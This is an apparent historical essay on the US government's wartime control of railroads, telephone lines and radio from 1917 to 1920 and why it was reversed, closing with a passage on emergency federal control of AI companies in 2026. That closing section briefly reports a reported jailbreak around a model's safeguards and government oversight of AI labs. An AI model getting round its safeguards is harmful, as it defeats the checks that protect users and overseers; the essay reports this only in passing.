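Congress expected mergers to do more for the weak lines. It told the commission to plan how to combine the country's railroads into a limited number of systems that would still compete with one another. Each system was to mix strong and weak lines so that all the systems could charge the same rates and earn roughly the same return. Railroads that merged under the plan were exempt from the antitrust laws. But the commission could not force railroads to merge, and prosperous companies had little reason to take on failing ones.

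The commission also gained the power to set minimum rates. It had spent most of its history stopping railroads from charging too much, but it could now stop a strong line from undercutting a weak one. Gordon's *Esch-Cummings Transportation Act 41 Stat. 456 (1920)* describes this as a change in the purpose of regulation, from preventing abuses to strengthening the industry. But railroads also now needed the commission's permission to issue stock or take on most kinds of debt, which addressed the old complaint about watered shares.

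Congress also let the commission override state fares that were so low they discriminated against interstate traffic. The states had fought McAdoo's rates in court. Wisconsin limited passenger fares to 2 cents a mile, and the commission ordered 3.6 cents. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order in 1922, reasoning that if passengers in one state paid too little, travelers and shippers elsewhere would have to make up the railroads' fair return. The commission now had in peacetime a power that McAdoo had held only as an emergency measure.

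### The Railroad Labor Board

Congress created a nine-member Railroad Labor Board to handle labor disputes. The president chose three members from the workers' nominees, three from the companies' nominees, and three of his own choice to represent the public. All nine needed the Senate's consent. A decision took five votes, and in a pay case at least one had to come from a public member. The unions had a third of the seats, down from half on the boards that settled grievances under McAdoo.

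The board had to consider wages for similar work in other industries, the cost of living, and the danger and skill involved in the job. It could suspend a raise that a company and its workers had already agreed on if the raise would probably force a large change in rates. Burleson had suggested a similar link between telephone wages and rates. But the board could not enforce its rulings. It could only announce that a railroad or a union had violated one and hope that public opinion would make the violator comply.

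### What became of the act

The new system's first decisions were expensive for shippers. In July 1920 the Labor Board raised railroad workers' pay by about 22 percent. At the end of the month the Interstate Commerce Commission valued the railroads at $18.9 billion and set out to give them a 6 percent return, about $1.13 billion a year. In late August, freight rates rose 40 percent in the East, 35 percent in much of the West, and 25 percent in the South and the far West. Passenger fares rose 20 percent.

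Then the economy slumped and traffic fell with it. The railroads earned about $600 million in 1921, a little over 3 percent of the commission's valuation, and the federal government did not make up the shortfall. Farmers were furious because crop prices had collapsed while the cost of shipping crops had risen. *On the Transportation Act of 1920* (Joy, 2021) describes Cummins defending the rate increases in October 1922, when they were a political problem for him in Iowa. He argued that holding rates too low would be an unconstitutional seizure of private property. By then the commission had cut freight rates by about a tenth.

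The Labor Board lasted only six years. In 1921 it cut wages by about 12 percent and ended the national agreements that Hines had signed. The next year it ordered another cut for shop workers, which lowered an experienced machinist's pay from 77 to 70 cents an hour. That was still slightly more than the 68 cents McAdoo had set in July 1918, but the workers had also lost many of the rules that Hines had given them. About 400,000 of them walked out on 1 July 1922. Some railroads had already defied the board's rulings, which weakened its authority to demand that the unions obey. In September the Attorney General, Harry Daugherty, obtained a sweeping court order against the strike, and most of the strikers eventually returned to work on the companies' terms. Congress abolished the board in 1926 through a law that the companies and the unions had largely negotiated themselves.

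Recapture led to disputes over how much the railroads were worth. A company owed money only if it earned more than 6 percent of the value of its property, so each one had reason to argue for a high valuation. The strong railroad in the example, with income of $9 million, owed $1.5 million if its property was valued at $100 million, but nothing at $150 million, because its income was exactly 6 percent of that amount. The Supreme Court upheld recapture in principle in 1924, but in 1929 it threw out a recapture order because the commission had not properly considered what the property would cost to build at current prices. The commission published its final merger plan that year, but the companies never carried it out.

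The Depression led Congress to end both recapture and the percentage rule in the *Emergency Railroad Transportation Act, 1933*. The act dropped every pending recapture claim and ordered the Treasury to return the fund, with its earnings, to the railroads that had paid into it. Instead of aiming for a target percentage, the commission was to weigh the effect of rates on traffic, the public's need for cheap and adequate service, and the railroads' need for revenue.

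The 1933 law also brought back a little of what McAdoo had done, without taking over the trains. A Federal Coordinator of Transportation could order railroads to share tracks and terminals if they did not arrange it voluntarily. But Congress barred him from issuing orders that put anyone then working for the railroads out of a job, which removed much of the saving. He used the power very little, and it expired in 1936.

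## Why federal operation was reversed

Railroad workers wanted the government to keep the railroads, while telephone and telegraph workers gave Burleson little support. The government returned both systems to their companies anyway, sooner than the law required.

That leaves two decisions to explain. Wilson and Congress gave up control early, although the government could have kept it for years while the peace treaty remained unratified. Congress also declined to buy the property, which was the only sure way to keep it. These decisions may have had different causes. Anger over telephone rates, for example, might explain an early return but not why Congress never bought the railroads. The wartime takeover of radio is a useful third case because the Navy bought part of that system outright.

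### The Navy and radio

The Radio Act of 1912, as quoted by the Naval Submarine League, allowed the president to close or take over any radio station "in time of war or public peril or disaster", with just compensation to the owner. Wilson used this power on 6 April 1917, the day the United States entered the war. According to Janson and Yoo, the Navy added more than fifty commercial stations to its own network and closed the rest. It also made amateurs take down their antennas.

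Even before the war, Navy leaders had wanted permanent control of radio. *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly* (Howeth, 1963) reports that Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels asked Congress in December 1916 to buy every commercial radio station within two years and to license no new ones. Daniels complained of interference between stations and duplicated work. Navy officials also worried about foreign ownership. American Marconi, the only important American operating company, was a subsidiary of British Marconi and could not show during the war that US citizens held most of its stock. A House committee under Joshua Alexander, a Missouri Democrat, held hearings on a radio bill in January 1917, but the break with Germany interrupted them.

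During the war the Navy bought Federal Telegraph's stations and American Marconi's coastal stations. The 1920s magazine Radio Broadcast reported that the government came to own practically every shore station in American territory except Marconi's high-power transoceanic stations.

Ten days after the armistice, Alexander introduced a new bill, with Wilson's support, to give the Navy permanent control of radio. At the hearings that December, Daniels praised the Navy's foresight in buying the stations. Representative George Edmonds of Pennsylvania replied that the Navy had bought them "without the consent of Congress" after the committee had refused to approve a purchase. The Marconi company and many amateurs opposed the bill, and the Post Office, the Army and the Commerce Department all wanted some control of radio. On 16 January 1919 the committee voted unanimously to set the bill aside.

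Most Navy officials then gave up on public ownership, but they still did not want British Marconi to regain its position. That spring, Marconi was negotiating for exclusive use of General Electric's Alexanderson alternator, the best transmitter for sending messages across the ocean. *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America* (Howeth, 1963) describes how two naval officers, Bullard and Hooper, persuaded General Electric's directors in April to end the talks. Bullard said that Wilson wanted an American-controlled company. The evidence for Wilson's part is indirect, because nobody looked into it until 1929, when Wilson and Bullard were both dead.

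General Electric had spent over $1 million on the alternator and now had no buyer, so the officers suggested that it start its own communications company. They drafted an agreement under which the Navy would urge Congress to give the company a monopoly. Daniels would not sign it without consulting his colleagues and members of Congress, and General Electric went ahead alone. In September it bought 364,826 shares of American Marconi from the British parent. In October it formed the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which took over American Marconi's business and staff. RCA's charter required every director to be a US citizen and limited foreigners to voting 20 percent of the stock. A naval officer sat in on board meetings.

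RCA got the high-power stations on 1 March 1920, the same day the railroads went back to their owners. The Navy kept the coastal stations it had bought. Congress let the Navy carry commercial messages where private service was inadequate, at first for two years and then permanently from 1927.

### Promises and expiry dates

Janson and Yoo argue that assurances that federal control would be temporary naturally limited how long it could last. Wilson, Sims and Aswell had all given such assurances about the wires, so Burleson's efforts to prolong federal control looked like bad faith. Aswell, who had sponsored the July 1918 resolution, said in the spring of 1919 that he owed Congress an apology "if government control means increase in rates."

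The expiry clauses cannot explain the timing, since none had taken effect. They mattered because anyone who wanted to keep the railroads or the wires under public control permanently had to get a new law through both houses, while opponents only had to block it.

But the clauses limiting how long federal control could last were partly a result of opposition to public ownership. Aswell's bill for permanent control of the telephones had failed before the House accepted his wartime version. Congress similarly wrote into the Federal Control Act that it was not deciding future railroad policy. If most members had wanted public ownership, they could have left out the time limits or repealed them later.

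### Losses and higher rates

Janson and Yoo write that perhaps the most important argument made at the 1919 hearings for returning the wires was that the government could not control costs. The timing of the rate increases is consistent with this. Burleson's long-distance increase took effect in January, he approved higher local rates in March, and by late April Wilson had agreed to return the lines. The higher rates also undercut the main promise of public ownership, cheaper service. The government's loss on the wires, about $13 million, was too small to force their return.

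The railroads lost far more, about $1.1 billion by the end of federal operation. The $500 million revolving fund could not cover that, so Hines needed more money from Congress and could not wait for the legal deadline. The shortfall is a good reason to expect an early return, but it does not explain the preference for private companies. According to Fetter's economics textbook chapter *Railroad Regulation*, net railroad earnings fell early in 1919, recovered in the middle of the year and were down nearly to zero by mid-1920. Congress therefore worked on the return while earnings were improving, and the worst results came after the companies had taken over.

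Heavy losses discredited federal operation of the railroads but not private operation. When the railroads lost money under private management in the slump of 1920, the Interstate Commerce Commission raised rates, and demands for a federal takeover did not revive. People took these losses as evidence that rates were too low, although they had taken losses under federal operation as evidence against government management. They seem to have judged the results this way because they already thought of private operation as normal.

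Radio also fits this explanation poorly, because the Navy's bill failed without a single vote in committee even though Howeth's account of the hearings contains no complaint about losses or rates.

### Owners who never left

The companies kept their shareholders, boards, accounts and legal existence throughout federal operation, and the government used their people and methods. McAdoo built the Railroad Administration on a structure that the railroad executive Daniel Willard had devised in early 1917, according to Financial History (2024). Burleson relied even more heavily on telephone and telegraph executives. Returning the property was therefore easy, and neither the Railroad Administration nor the Post Office had created an organization that could readily operate without the companies.

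Keeping the railroads would have been expensive, since the Interstate Commerce Commission valued them at $18.9 billion in 1920. The government had borrowed about $26 billion for the war, so buying the railroads at that price would have increased its war debt by roughly 70 percent. Railroad revenue might have covered the interest, but Congress would still have had to take on the debt just after the largest borrowing in the country's history.

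Radio gives the best evidence that ownership affected what the government kept. The Navy kept the coastal stations, which it had bought, and gave up the high-power stations, which it had only operated. The coastal stations cost little enough that the Navy could buy them without first asking Congress. This does not prove that ownership was decisive, because the Navy needed coastal stations to talk to its own ships and might have wanted to keep them even if it had not bought them.

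France, like the United States, came out of the war with the kind of telephone ownership it had before. The French government had owned the telephone system since 1889, and the service was so poor that a subscribers' group had called it a national shame in 1909. In 1921 the French parliament debated selling the network to private owners, according to John and Laborie, but the state kept it. The French were not obviously happier with public telephones than Americans were with Burleson's, but ending public ownership in France would have required a new law, as would continuing federal operation in the United States.

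### Supporters, opponents and the president

McAdoo, Burleson and Daniels, all members of Wilson's Cabinet, each asked Congress to let the government keep what he was running. All three failed, so support from the officials in charge was not enough to continue federal operation.

The railroad unions gave McAdoo's successors a much larger base of support than Burleson ever had. Railroad workers had gained much more from federal operation than telephone and telegraph workers had, which probably explains the two groups' disagreement better than any difference in politics.

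Union support may also have prolonged federal operation of the railroads. The government held them for almost sixteen months after the armistice and held the wires for less than nine. But Congress had much more to settle before it could return the railroads, and the companies wanted to wait for a new law. Janson and Yoo, drawing on a history of the takeover, say that the railroads were in no hurry because the Railroad Administration had been more generous with rates than the Interstate Commerce Commission.

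Supporters of continued federal control of the railroads never united behind one proposal. They disagreed about whether the government should buy the railroads or only run them for a few more years, and about who should manage them. Opponents also disagreed among themselves, especially about guaranteed returns and strikes, but companies, investors and most organized shippers all accepted that the railroads should return to their owners.

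Wilson chose March 1920 as the date to return the railroads, although he had the legal power to hold them longer. He had supported the Navy's radio bill, but he told Congress in December 1918 that he had no confident judgment about the railroads, and in the spring of 1919 he was in Paris negotiating the peace. A president committed to public ownership might still have lost in Congress, but he could have kept the question open until after the 1920 election.

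### The 1918 election and the Red Scare

The Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1918, and historians often treat this as ending any chance of public ownership. Howeth writes that after the election, thoughts of government ownership were "but little short of utopian." The Republican majority certainly shaped the railroad law, whose main authors were Esch and Cummins.

The Congress elected in November 1918 did not meet until 19 May 1919. Democrats still controlled the House in January, when Alexander's committee rejected the Navy's bill and most of Moon's committee wanted to return the telephones by the end of the year. The old Congress also did not grant McAdoo's request for five more years of federal railroad operation. The election may have influenced these Democrats, who knew that their party had lost and that a new law could soon be repealed. But it cannot be the whole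 explanation, because they had the power to act and did not use it.

The Red Scare, the fear of revolution that spread in 1919, came too late to explain most of the decisions to end federal operation. Mail bombs and a wave of strikes alarmed the public that spring and summer, and the Justice Department began its mass arrests of suspected radicals in November. By then the government had returned the telephone lines to their owners, and Wilson had promised in May to return the railroads.

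Fear of radical labor probably hurt the Plumb Plan, which reached the House as a bill in August. Opponents could call a board with elected workers a soviet, and few members of Congress wanted to defend the plan against that charge that autumn. Yet the same Congress dropped Cummins's ban on railroad strikes from the final law. If fear of radical labor had decided railroad policy, the strike ban should have been one of the easiest provisions to keep.

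### Capital and changing technology

Janson and Yoo conclude from the return to private ownership that government operation works best when technology is fairly stable, the business needs little new investment and its supporters have realistic expectations. A private company can fund new equipment by selling shares to people who are willing to take a risk, while a government has to pay for it from taxes, borrowing or the revenue of the business, and its managers have reason to avoid risk. Janson and Yoo also point to Europe, where public agencies protected their telegraphs from competition by the telephone.

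Telephones needed a lot of capital. AT&T installed 168,000 new ones in the first quarter of 1919, which cost some $25 million at about $150 each. The railroads also needed heavy investment, and McAdoo complained that he could not plan it without a longer term of federal control.

Public ownership might not have made capital harder to raise. The government could borrow at much lower rates than AT&T, though taxpayers would have carried the risk, which may be a good reason to object. The shortage of capital in 1919 came largely from uncertainty about who would own the lines in a few years. Either permanent government ownership or an immediate return to private owners would have removed that uncertainty.

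The point about technology does not fit the three cases very well. Railroad technology was changing slowly, but the railroads were still returned to their owners. Radio technology was changing fast, and competing companies held patents on different parts of the vacuum tube, so none could freely build the best equipment. Janson and Yoo themselves describe how the Navy solved this problem by protecting manufacturers from patent claims. After the war, private companies had to solve it again by licensing their patents to one another. France kept its public telephone system and modernized it partly with American equipment.

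Janson and Yoo may still be right that governments are bad at running fast-changing industries over the long run, but the federal government ran radio for less than three years and telephones for one, which is too short a time to test the claim. Their argument is more useful as advice about public ownership than as an explanation of what Congress did in 1919, when witnesses talked mostly about wages, rates and who would pay.

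### Did government shrink to its old size?

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that American government grew by a ratchet effect, expanding suddenly in a crisis and then shrinking, but not all the way back. Higgs was mainly interested in the government's authority over economic decisions, which can grow even if its spending does not. He also thought that a crisis changed what people believed government could and should do, making them more willing to accept intervention the next time.

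The ratchet effect is the difference between the government's authority after a crisis and what it would have been without one. Suppose federal authority stood at 100 on some scale in 1916 and was growing by 2 points a year. Without a war, it would have reached 108 by 1920. If it instead jumped to 180 during the war and fell to 115 by 1920, the ratchet effect accounts for only 7 of the 15 added points.

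The railroads fit Higgs's pattern fairly well. The government gave up its power to run the trains, but the Interstate Commerce Commission gained new authority over minimum rates, mergers, railroad securities and fares within states. It is uncertain how much of this the war caused. Congress had been strengthening the commission since 1906, and the House had passed a bill to regulate railroad securities in 1914. Congress also repealed one of the new powers, recapture, in 1933. The Railroad Administration existed until 1926, according to *The Great Railroad War*, a book review in Railway Age, but it had little left to do except settle accounts.

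The federal government also kept a role in settling railroad labor disputes after Congress abolished the Railroad Labor Board in 1926. The unions had lost most of the national agreements that Hines signed, but in 1934 Congress revived another part of federal operation. It set up a national board to decide railroad workers' grievances, with equal numbers of members from the companies and the unions, much like the boards McAdoo had created in 1918.

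Wartime operation of the telephone lines did little to expand federal power permanently. Burleson had set local rates across the country, and the Supreme Court had upheld his power to do so. But in 1930 the Court required local telephone service to be separated from interstate service for rate regulation, and in 1934 Congress barred the new Federal Communications Commission from regulating rates within a state. Janson and Yoo suspect that Burleson's treatment of the state commissions made later officials wary of federal power. Federal railroad regulators, by contrast, kept the power to override state fares. Most of what survived from Burleson's year, including the connection charge and standard long-distance rates, was useful to the telephone companies.

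Public opinion may even have moved in the opposite direction to the one Higgs describes. Janson and Yoo quote the legal scholar Christopher May, who thought the takeover's most lasting effect was "to discredit the principle of state socialism." Bell's publicists had been trying to do that since 1914, so the takeover was not the only cause. The episode is still used to discredit socialism. Barone's newspaper column *America's peak socialism* (2026) presents the wartime economy, including the seizure of the railroads, as socialism that America abandoned. The label fits poorly, because the shareholders kept their property and the government guaranteed their income.

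Mises Daily's *War Collectivism in World War I* (1972) makes a bolder claim than Higgs, that big business largely ran the war economy through the government and that this economy was the model for American capitalism for the rest of the century. The description fits Burleson's arrangements with Bell, but it is much less convincing for the railroads, where McAdoo made managers leave their companies, bypassed the owners to raise wages, and gave the unions half the seats on his labor boards.

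The legal power to seize railroads lasted longest. Congress left the 1916 army clause in place, and President Harry Truman cited it when he seized railroads during a labor dispute in 1946. The Truman Library's *Possession, Control, and Operation of Certain Railroads* reproduces the order. Truman used the clause again in 1950, and the government formally held the railroads until 1952. In these seizures the companies' own managers kept running the trains, so later presidents used McAdoo's legal power without recreating his organization.

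### The railroads in the Second World War

Twenty-four years after McAdoo took over the railroads, President Franklin Roosevelt left them under their companies' control. On 18 December 1941 he created the Office of Defense Transportation to coordinate them and chose Joseph Eastman, chairman of the Interstate Commerce Commission, to lead it. According to *Transporting the Goods*, a chapter in a government history of the war, Eastman believed that "actual management should remain in private hands."

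There is some evidence that memories of the earlier war affected such decisions. Officials gave the new office powers over local transportation that they could have given to the commission, because a temporary agency would "raise no question about the Federal Government continuing in this field." This concern resembles the suspicion that had followed Burleson and Daniels, although the history does not connect the two. Members of Congress also objected to cost-plus shipbuilding contracts because of abuses in the First World War. Between the wars, railroad executives helped set up regional boards of shippers, partly to prevent another pile-up at the ports.

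The government was willing to take over transportation when it saw a need. Shortly after Pearl Harbor, demand for cargo space was more than twice the supply. In April 1942 the government made all American ocean-going ships subject to requisition, and the shipping companies became its operating agents. The railroads were in much better shape. Their freight traffic reached new highs and they carried 83 percent more passenger-miles in 1942 than in 1941, with comparatively little congestion. They were also earning good profits and did not need the large rate increases they had wanted in 1917.

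The difference in conditions therefore explains most of Roosevelt's choice, and that difference came partly from what people had learned in 1918. Eastman's office required permits for freight bound for the ports, as McAdoo's staff had done, so that loaded cars would not wait there for ships. The Interstate Commerce Commission already had emergency powers over freight cars and routes, many of which Congress had given it in 1920. Roosevelt could get much of what McAdoo had achieved, but without taking over the railroads. The government had kept some of its wartime powers as ordinary regulation, and this ratchet made a second takeover less necessary.

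Roosevelt interrupted private management during World War II by seizing the railroads for about three weeks from December 1943. He did so to prevent a strike and had no plan to unify the lines.

### Comparing the three cases

Public ownership probably failed because the companies still owned most of the property and Congress had no majority for buying it. Losses, rate increases and the need for investment helped determine when the companies got the lines back and on what terms. The government's powers over the lines were temporary, which helped opponents of public ownership.

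The decisions on radio, the railroads and the telephone lines were not independent, because the same president and the same two Congresses made all three within about a year and a half, and members who disliked one proposal had reason to distrust the others. All three takeovers also began in a war that soon ended, so they are not evidence of what happens when an emergency has no clear end.

| Explanation | Railroads | Wires | Radio | What three cases cannot settle |
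|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary powers | Went back early; keeping them for good needed a new law | Same | Same, except for stations the Navy had bought | Whether control would have lasted under a law with no end date |
| Losses and higher rates | Large losses, but no rate increase in 1919 | Small loss and very unpopular increases | Little sign of either | Whether cheap service would have saved public control |
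| Owners kept title | Yes, and they got the railroads back | Yes, and they got the wires back | Mixed; the Navy kept what it had bought | Whether Congress objected more to the price or to the principle |
| Weak or divided support | Strong unions, but several rival plans | Little support outside the Post Office | Rival departments and a hostile industry | How much support would have been enough |
| Politics of 1918 to 1920 | A Republican Congress wrote the law, but the extension had already stalled | A committee under a Democrat favored return | A committee under a Democrat rejected the bill | How far the 1918 election swayed Democrats still in office |
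| Capital and technology | Heavy investment, stable technology | Heavy investment, changing technology | Fast-changing technology | How a stable industry that needed little capital would have fared |

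## What the episode suggests for emergency control of AI

As of early December 2026, the federal government does not run any AI company, but in the past year the Pentagon has threatened to compel one to supply its product on the military's terms, and the White House has discussed taking shares in several. The takeovers of 1917 and 1918 are some guide to what might happen if a president went further, although an AI company is a very different kind of property from a railroad.

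### The disputes of 2026

Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model, which is a program trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. US defense and intelligence agencies have used it since 2024. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but would not allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

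On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with it.

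The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. A month later an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation that the Pentagon had made under a different rule. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to keep it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). On 20 November Morse thought the court probably would (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

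In 1919 Judge Hand and the Supreme Court refused to examine whether Wilson had needed the cables and telephone lines, or why he took them. The California judge examined both questions. She found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after taking two of the three actions it defended. She could go further than Hand partly because the supply-chain law sets conditions, whereas the 1918 resolution required only the president's own judgment. But the appeals court deferred to the Pentagon, so an AI company could not count on judges to question a takeover.

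In mid-2026 the government also temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that officials believed they had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, apparently after a warning from Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. It was unclear who had the authority to decide, whereas Wilson's proclamations named the laws he was using.

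The talks about shares began in June, when Trump said he wanted AI companies to give the public a stake. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, then proposed giving the government 5 percent of the company, according to a news report quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026). That stake was worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that Senator Bernie Sanders has argued that the government should own 50 percent of large AI companies. Half of OpenAI would be worth $426 billion at the same valuation.

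### What the Defense Production Act permits

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, and has repeatedly extended its expiry date, most recently in a stopgap budget law. A draft of that law, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the Senate passed the stopgap 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and that Trump signed it in early September. In October, the administration announced a plan to use the Act to raise fuel output, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. The Act's main powers remain in force, but they will lapse in a few days unless Congress extends them again.

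The original Act had seven titles. Levin (2025), in *Statement of Adam G. Levin*, told a House subcommittee that Congress let four of them lapse in 1953, including those for requisitioning property, controlling wages and prices, and settling labor disputes. Together, those four titles came much closer to McAdoo's powers in 1918 than anything that survives.

| Power | Status in early December 2026 | Possible use with an AI company |
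|---|---|---|
| Priorities (Title I) | In force until 11 December | Put government orders ahead of other customers' |
| Compulsory contracts and allocation (Title I) | In force until 11 December | Make a company accept government work or direct its computing capacity |
| Financial support (Title III) | In force until 11 December | Lend money, subsidize production or promise to buy |
| Information gathering (Title VII) | In force until 11 December | Require reports on training and safety tests |
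| Voluntary agreements (Title VII) | No expiry date | Let rival companies cooperate |
| Requisition of property (Title II) | Lapsed on 30 June 1953 | None |

In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) writes that Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I of the act. He thinks the government clearly has the right to have its orders for an existing product filled first, and a plausible but contested case for demanding Claude without Anthropic's contractual restrictions. The government could say it wanted the same model on different terms, since the law lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could answer that Claude without restrictions is a product it doesn't sell to anyone.

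Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Commerce Department rules normally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. Retraining might also count as compelled speech, though the courts have not settled whether a company expresses itself by training a model. An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* said the government had never used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe.

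All these arguments concern a government that wants more from a company, but in the Fable 5 dispute officials wanted less. The Act fits that aim badly because Congress designed it to keep factories supplying the military. A president might try to stop a dangerous training run by allocating its computers to other work. But he would probably have to show that computing capacity was scarce and essential to defense, and that he could not meet the military's needs without severely disrupting the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these conditions, which do not include danger from the model itself.

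### The limit on seizure without Congress

In April 1952, with the Korean War under way and steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman had seized the railroads in 1950 under the 1916 army clause, but that clause did not cover steel, so he relied on his general powers as president and commander in chief. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

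Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that a president's power to seize property must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither gave Truman that power. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected a general power to seize plants in labor disputes. The requisition title of the Defense Production Act was still in force in 1952, but the government considered its procedure too slow for the crisis and had not followed it.

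Later courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorized an action, uncertain when Congress had said nothing, and weakest when the action went against what Congress wanted. McAdoo's takeover of the railroads had clear authority from Congress. A president who seized an AI company today without a new law would be in a much weaker position. The company's lawyers could point out that Congress once gave presidents broad power to requisition property and let it expire in 1953. The government could reply that letting a power expire is different from forbidding its use, and that nobody was thinking about AI at the time.

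Some narrower seizure laws are still in force. A version of the 1916 clause remains, but it covers only transportation. The Selective Service Act allows a president to take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders. The Communications Act allows a president to control wire communication facilities after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. It is unclear whether either act would cover an AI company or its data centers, since Congress wrote them with factories and telephone exchanges in mind.

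*Youngstown* limits what a president can do alone, but Congress can still authorize a takeover, and it can act quickly. Wilson signed the telephone resolution nineteen days after it was introduced, with very little evidence that he needed it. An AI company's best protection against a hasty seizure might therefore be the time Congress takes to vote, which could be very short in a real emergency.

### Arguments over public ownership

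Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that if investors give up on the leading AI companies, the government should turn their research into national laboratories and run their computers like a public utility. They say these companies may never earn a lasting profit because AI models cost a great deal to train, lose their value within months and face free competitors that are only slightly worse.

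This is a plan for rescuing a failing company and would not help much if a profitable one built something dangerous. A failing company would be cheap, which avoids one problem that stopped Congress from buying the railroads. But taxpayers would then own a business that investors had rejected for losing money, and Congress would have to keep paying for new models.

Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to use the Defense Production Act to take AI companies without paying their owners. He sees this as a question of sovereignty, since a few executives control a technology that some of their own researchers think could kill everyone. This is a serious argument for public control, but it does not justify paying the shareholders nothing. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation, and the Act has not included a power to requisition property since 1953. Even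 during World War I, Congress paid the railroad and telephone companies, arguably too much.

The R Street Institute rejects both full public ownership and government shareholdings. It argues that officials would pick winners, companies would compete for political favor, and the government could influence what AI models tell people. It cites the Trump administration's use of its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. The Bell System's experience supports the worry that companies would gain influence over their supervisors, since AT&T executives ended up running the telephones for the Post Office. But the institute's alternatives, broad taxes and general regulation, would do little in an emergency that left no time to write the rules.

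A Cairo Review article predicts soft nationalization, in which the government gradually gains control of private AI companies. The government would first require reporting and safety tests, then require permission for some releases, and later bring companies into classified military work. A full takeover would become likely only if these steps failed or a crisis occurred. The railroads partly fit this pattern. Decades of regulation and several months of military priority orders preceded the 1917 takeover, and by 1941 regulators had enough power that Roosevelt could leave the railroads in private hands.

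Schneier and Sanders and the R Street Institute draw on national laboratories and on airline and broadcasting regulation, but neither discusses the federal operation of 1917 to 1920. Ackerman contrasts his proposal with France's nationalizations of the 1980s, for which the government paid heavily, and The Cairo Review compares AI companies to defense contractors. The wartime takeovers are a closer precedent for emergency control, because the government took over working companies quickly and was supposed to give them back.

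### Who would run the companies?

Burleson left telephone managers in their jobs because the Post Office had nobody to replace them. A government that took over an AI company would probably depend on its existing staff even more. McAdoo's officials could count the freight cars stuck outside a terminal, and the Interstate Commerce Commission had collected railroad accounts for decades. But only a few people inside an AI company might know important facts about a model, such as how it was trained and which safety tests it failed.

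The government has some expertise of its own. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models that companies submit voluntarily. According to The Cairo Review, Trump issued an order in June 2026 inviting leading companies to give the government access to new models before release. But a company that chooses what to show the evaluators has an advantage like the one AT&T had when Burleson asked its executives to survey their own system.

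McAdoo's rule that managers resign their company posts would be a better model than Burleson's arrangement, but it might not go far enough. An AI executive who resigned but kept shares in the company would still gain from decisions that raised its value. The government could require such managers to sell their shares or put them in a trust, though some would then refuse to stay.

Putting rival companies under one management might also help less than it did in 1918. Railroads could move more freight once they stopped competing for it, because one company's spare track could relieve another's jammed line. AI companies could similarly share computers. They might also find it easier to slow down, since a guaranteed income would protect them if customers left for a rival. But foreign AI companies could keep working and take customers from American ones, while no foreign railroad could carry freight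 from Chicago to New York.

AI companies could also cooperate without a takeover. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and gives those companies a defense against antitrust suits. This power does not expire with the rest of the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). It resembles the Interstate Commerce Commission's 1917 suggestion that Congress let the railroads unify themselves. But an AI company that delayed a new model would lose income, as a railroad did when it gave up traffic, so an agreement would probably need a way to share the loss.

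### What would the owners get?

Wilson promised the railroads fair payment on the day he announced the takeover, although his lawyers needed another ten months to finish the standard contract. A similar promise would be harder to make to an AI company because the railroad formula was based on past profits.

Take a company with OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, and suppose it had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in one quarter, on revenue of $10 billion. At that rate it would lose $43.6 billion in a year. If Congress used a three-year average, as it did for the railroads, and the company had broken even in each of the other two years, its yearly payment would be:

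*(0 + 0 − $43.6 billion) ÷ 3 ≈ −$14.5 billion*

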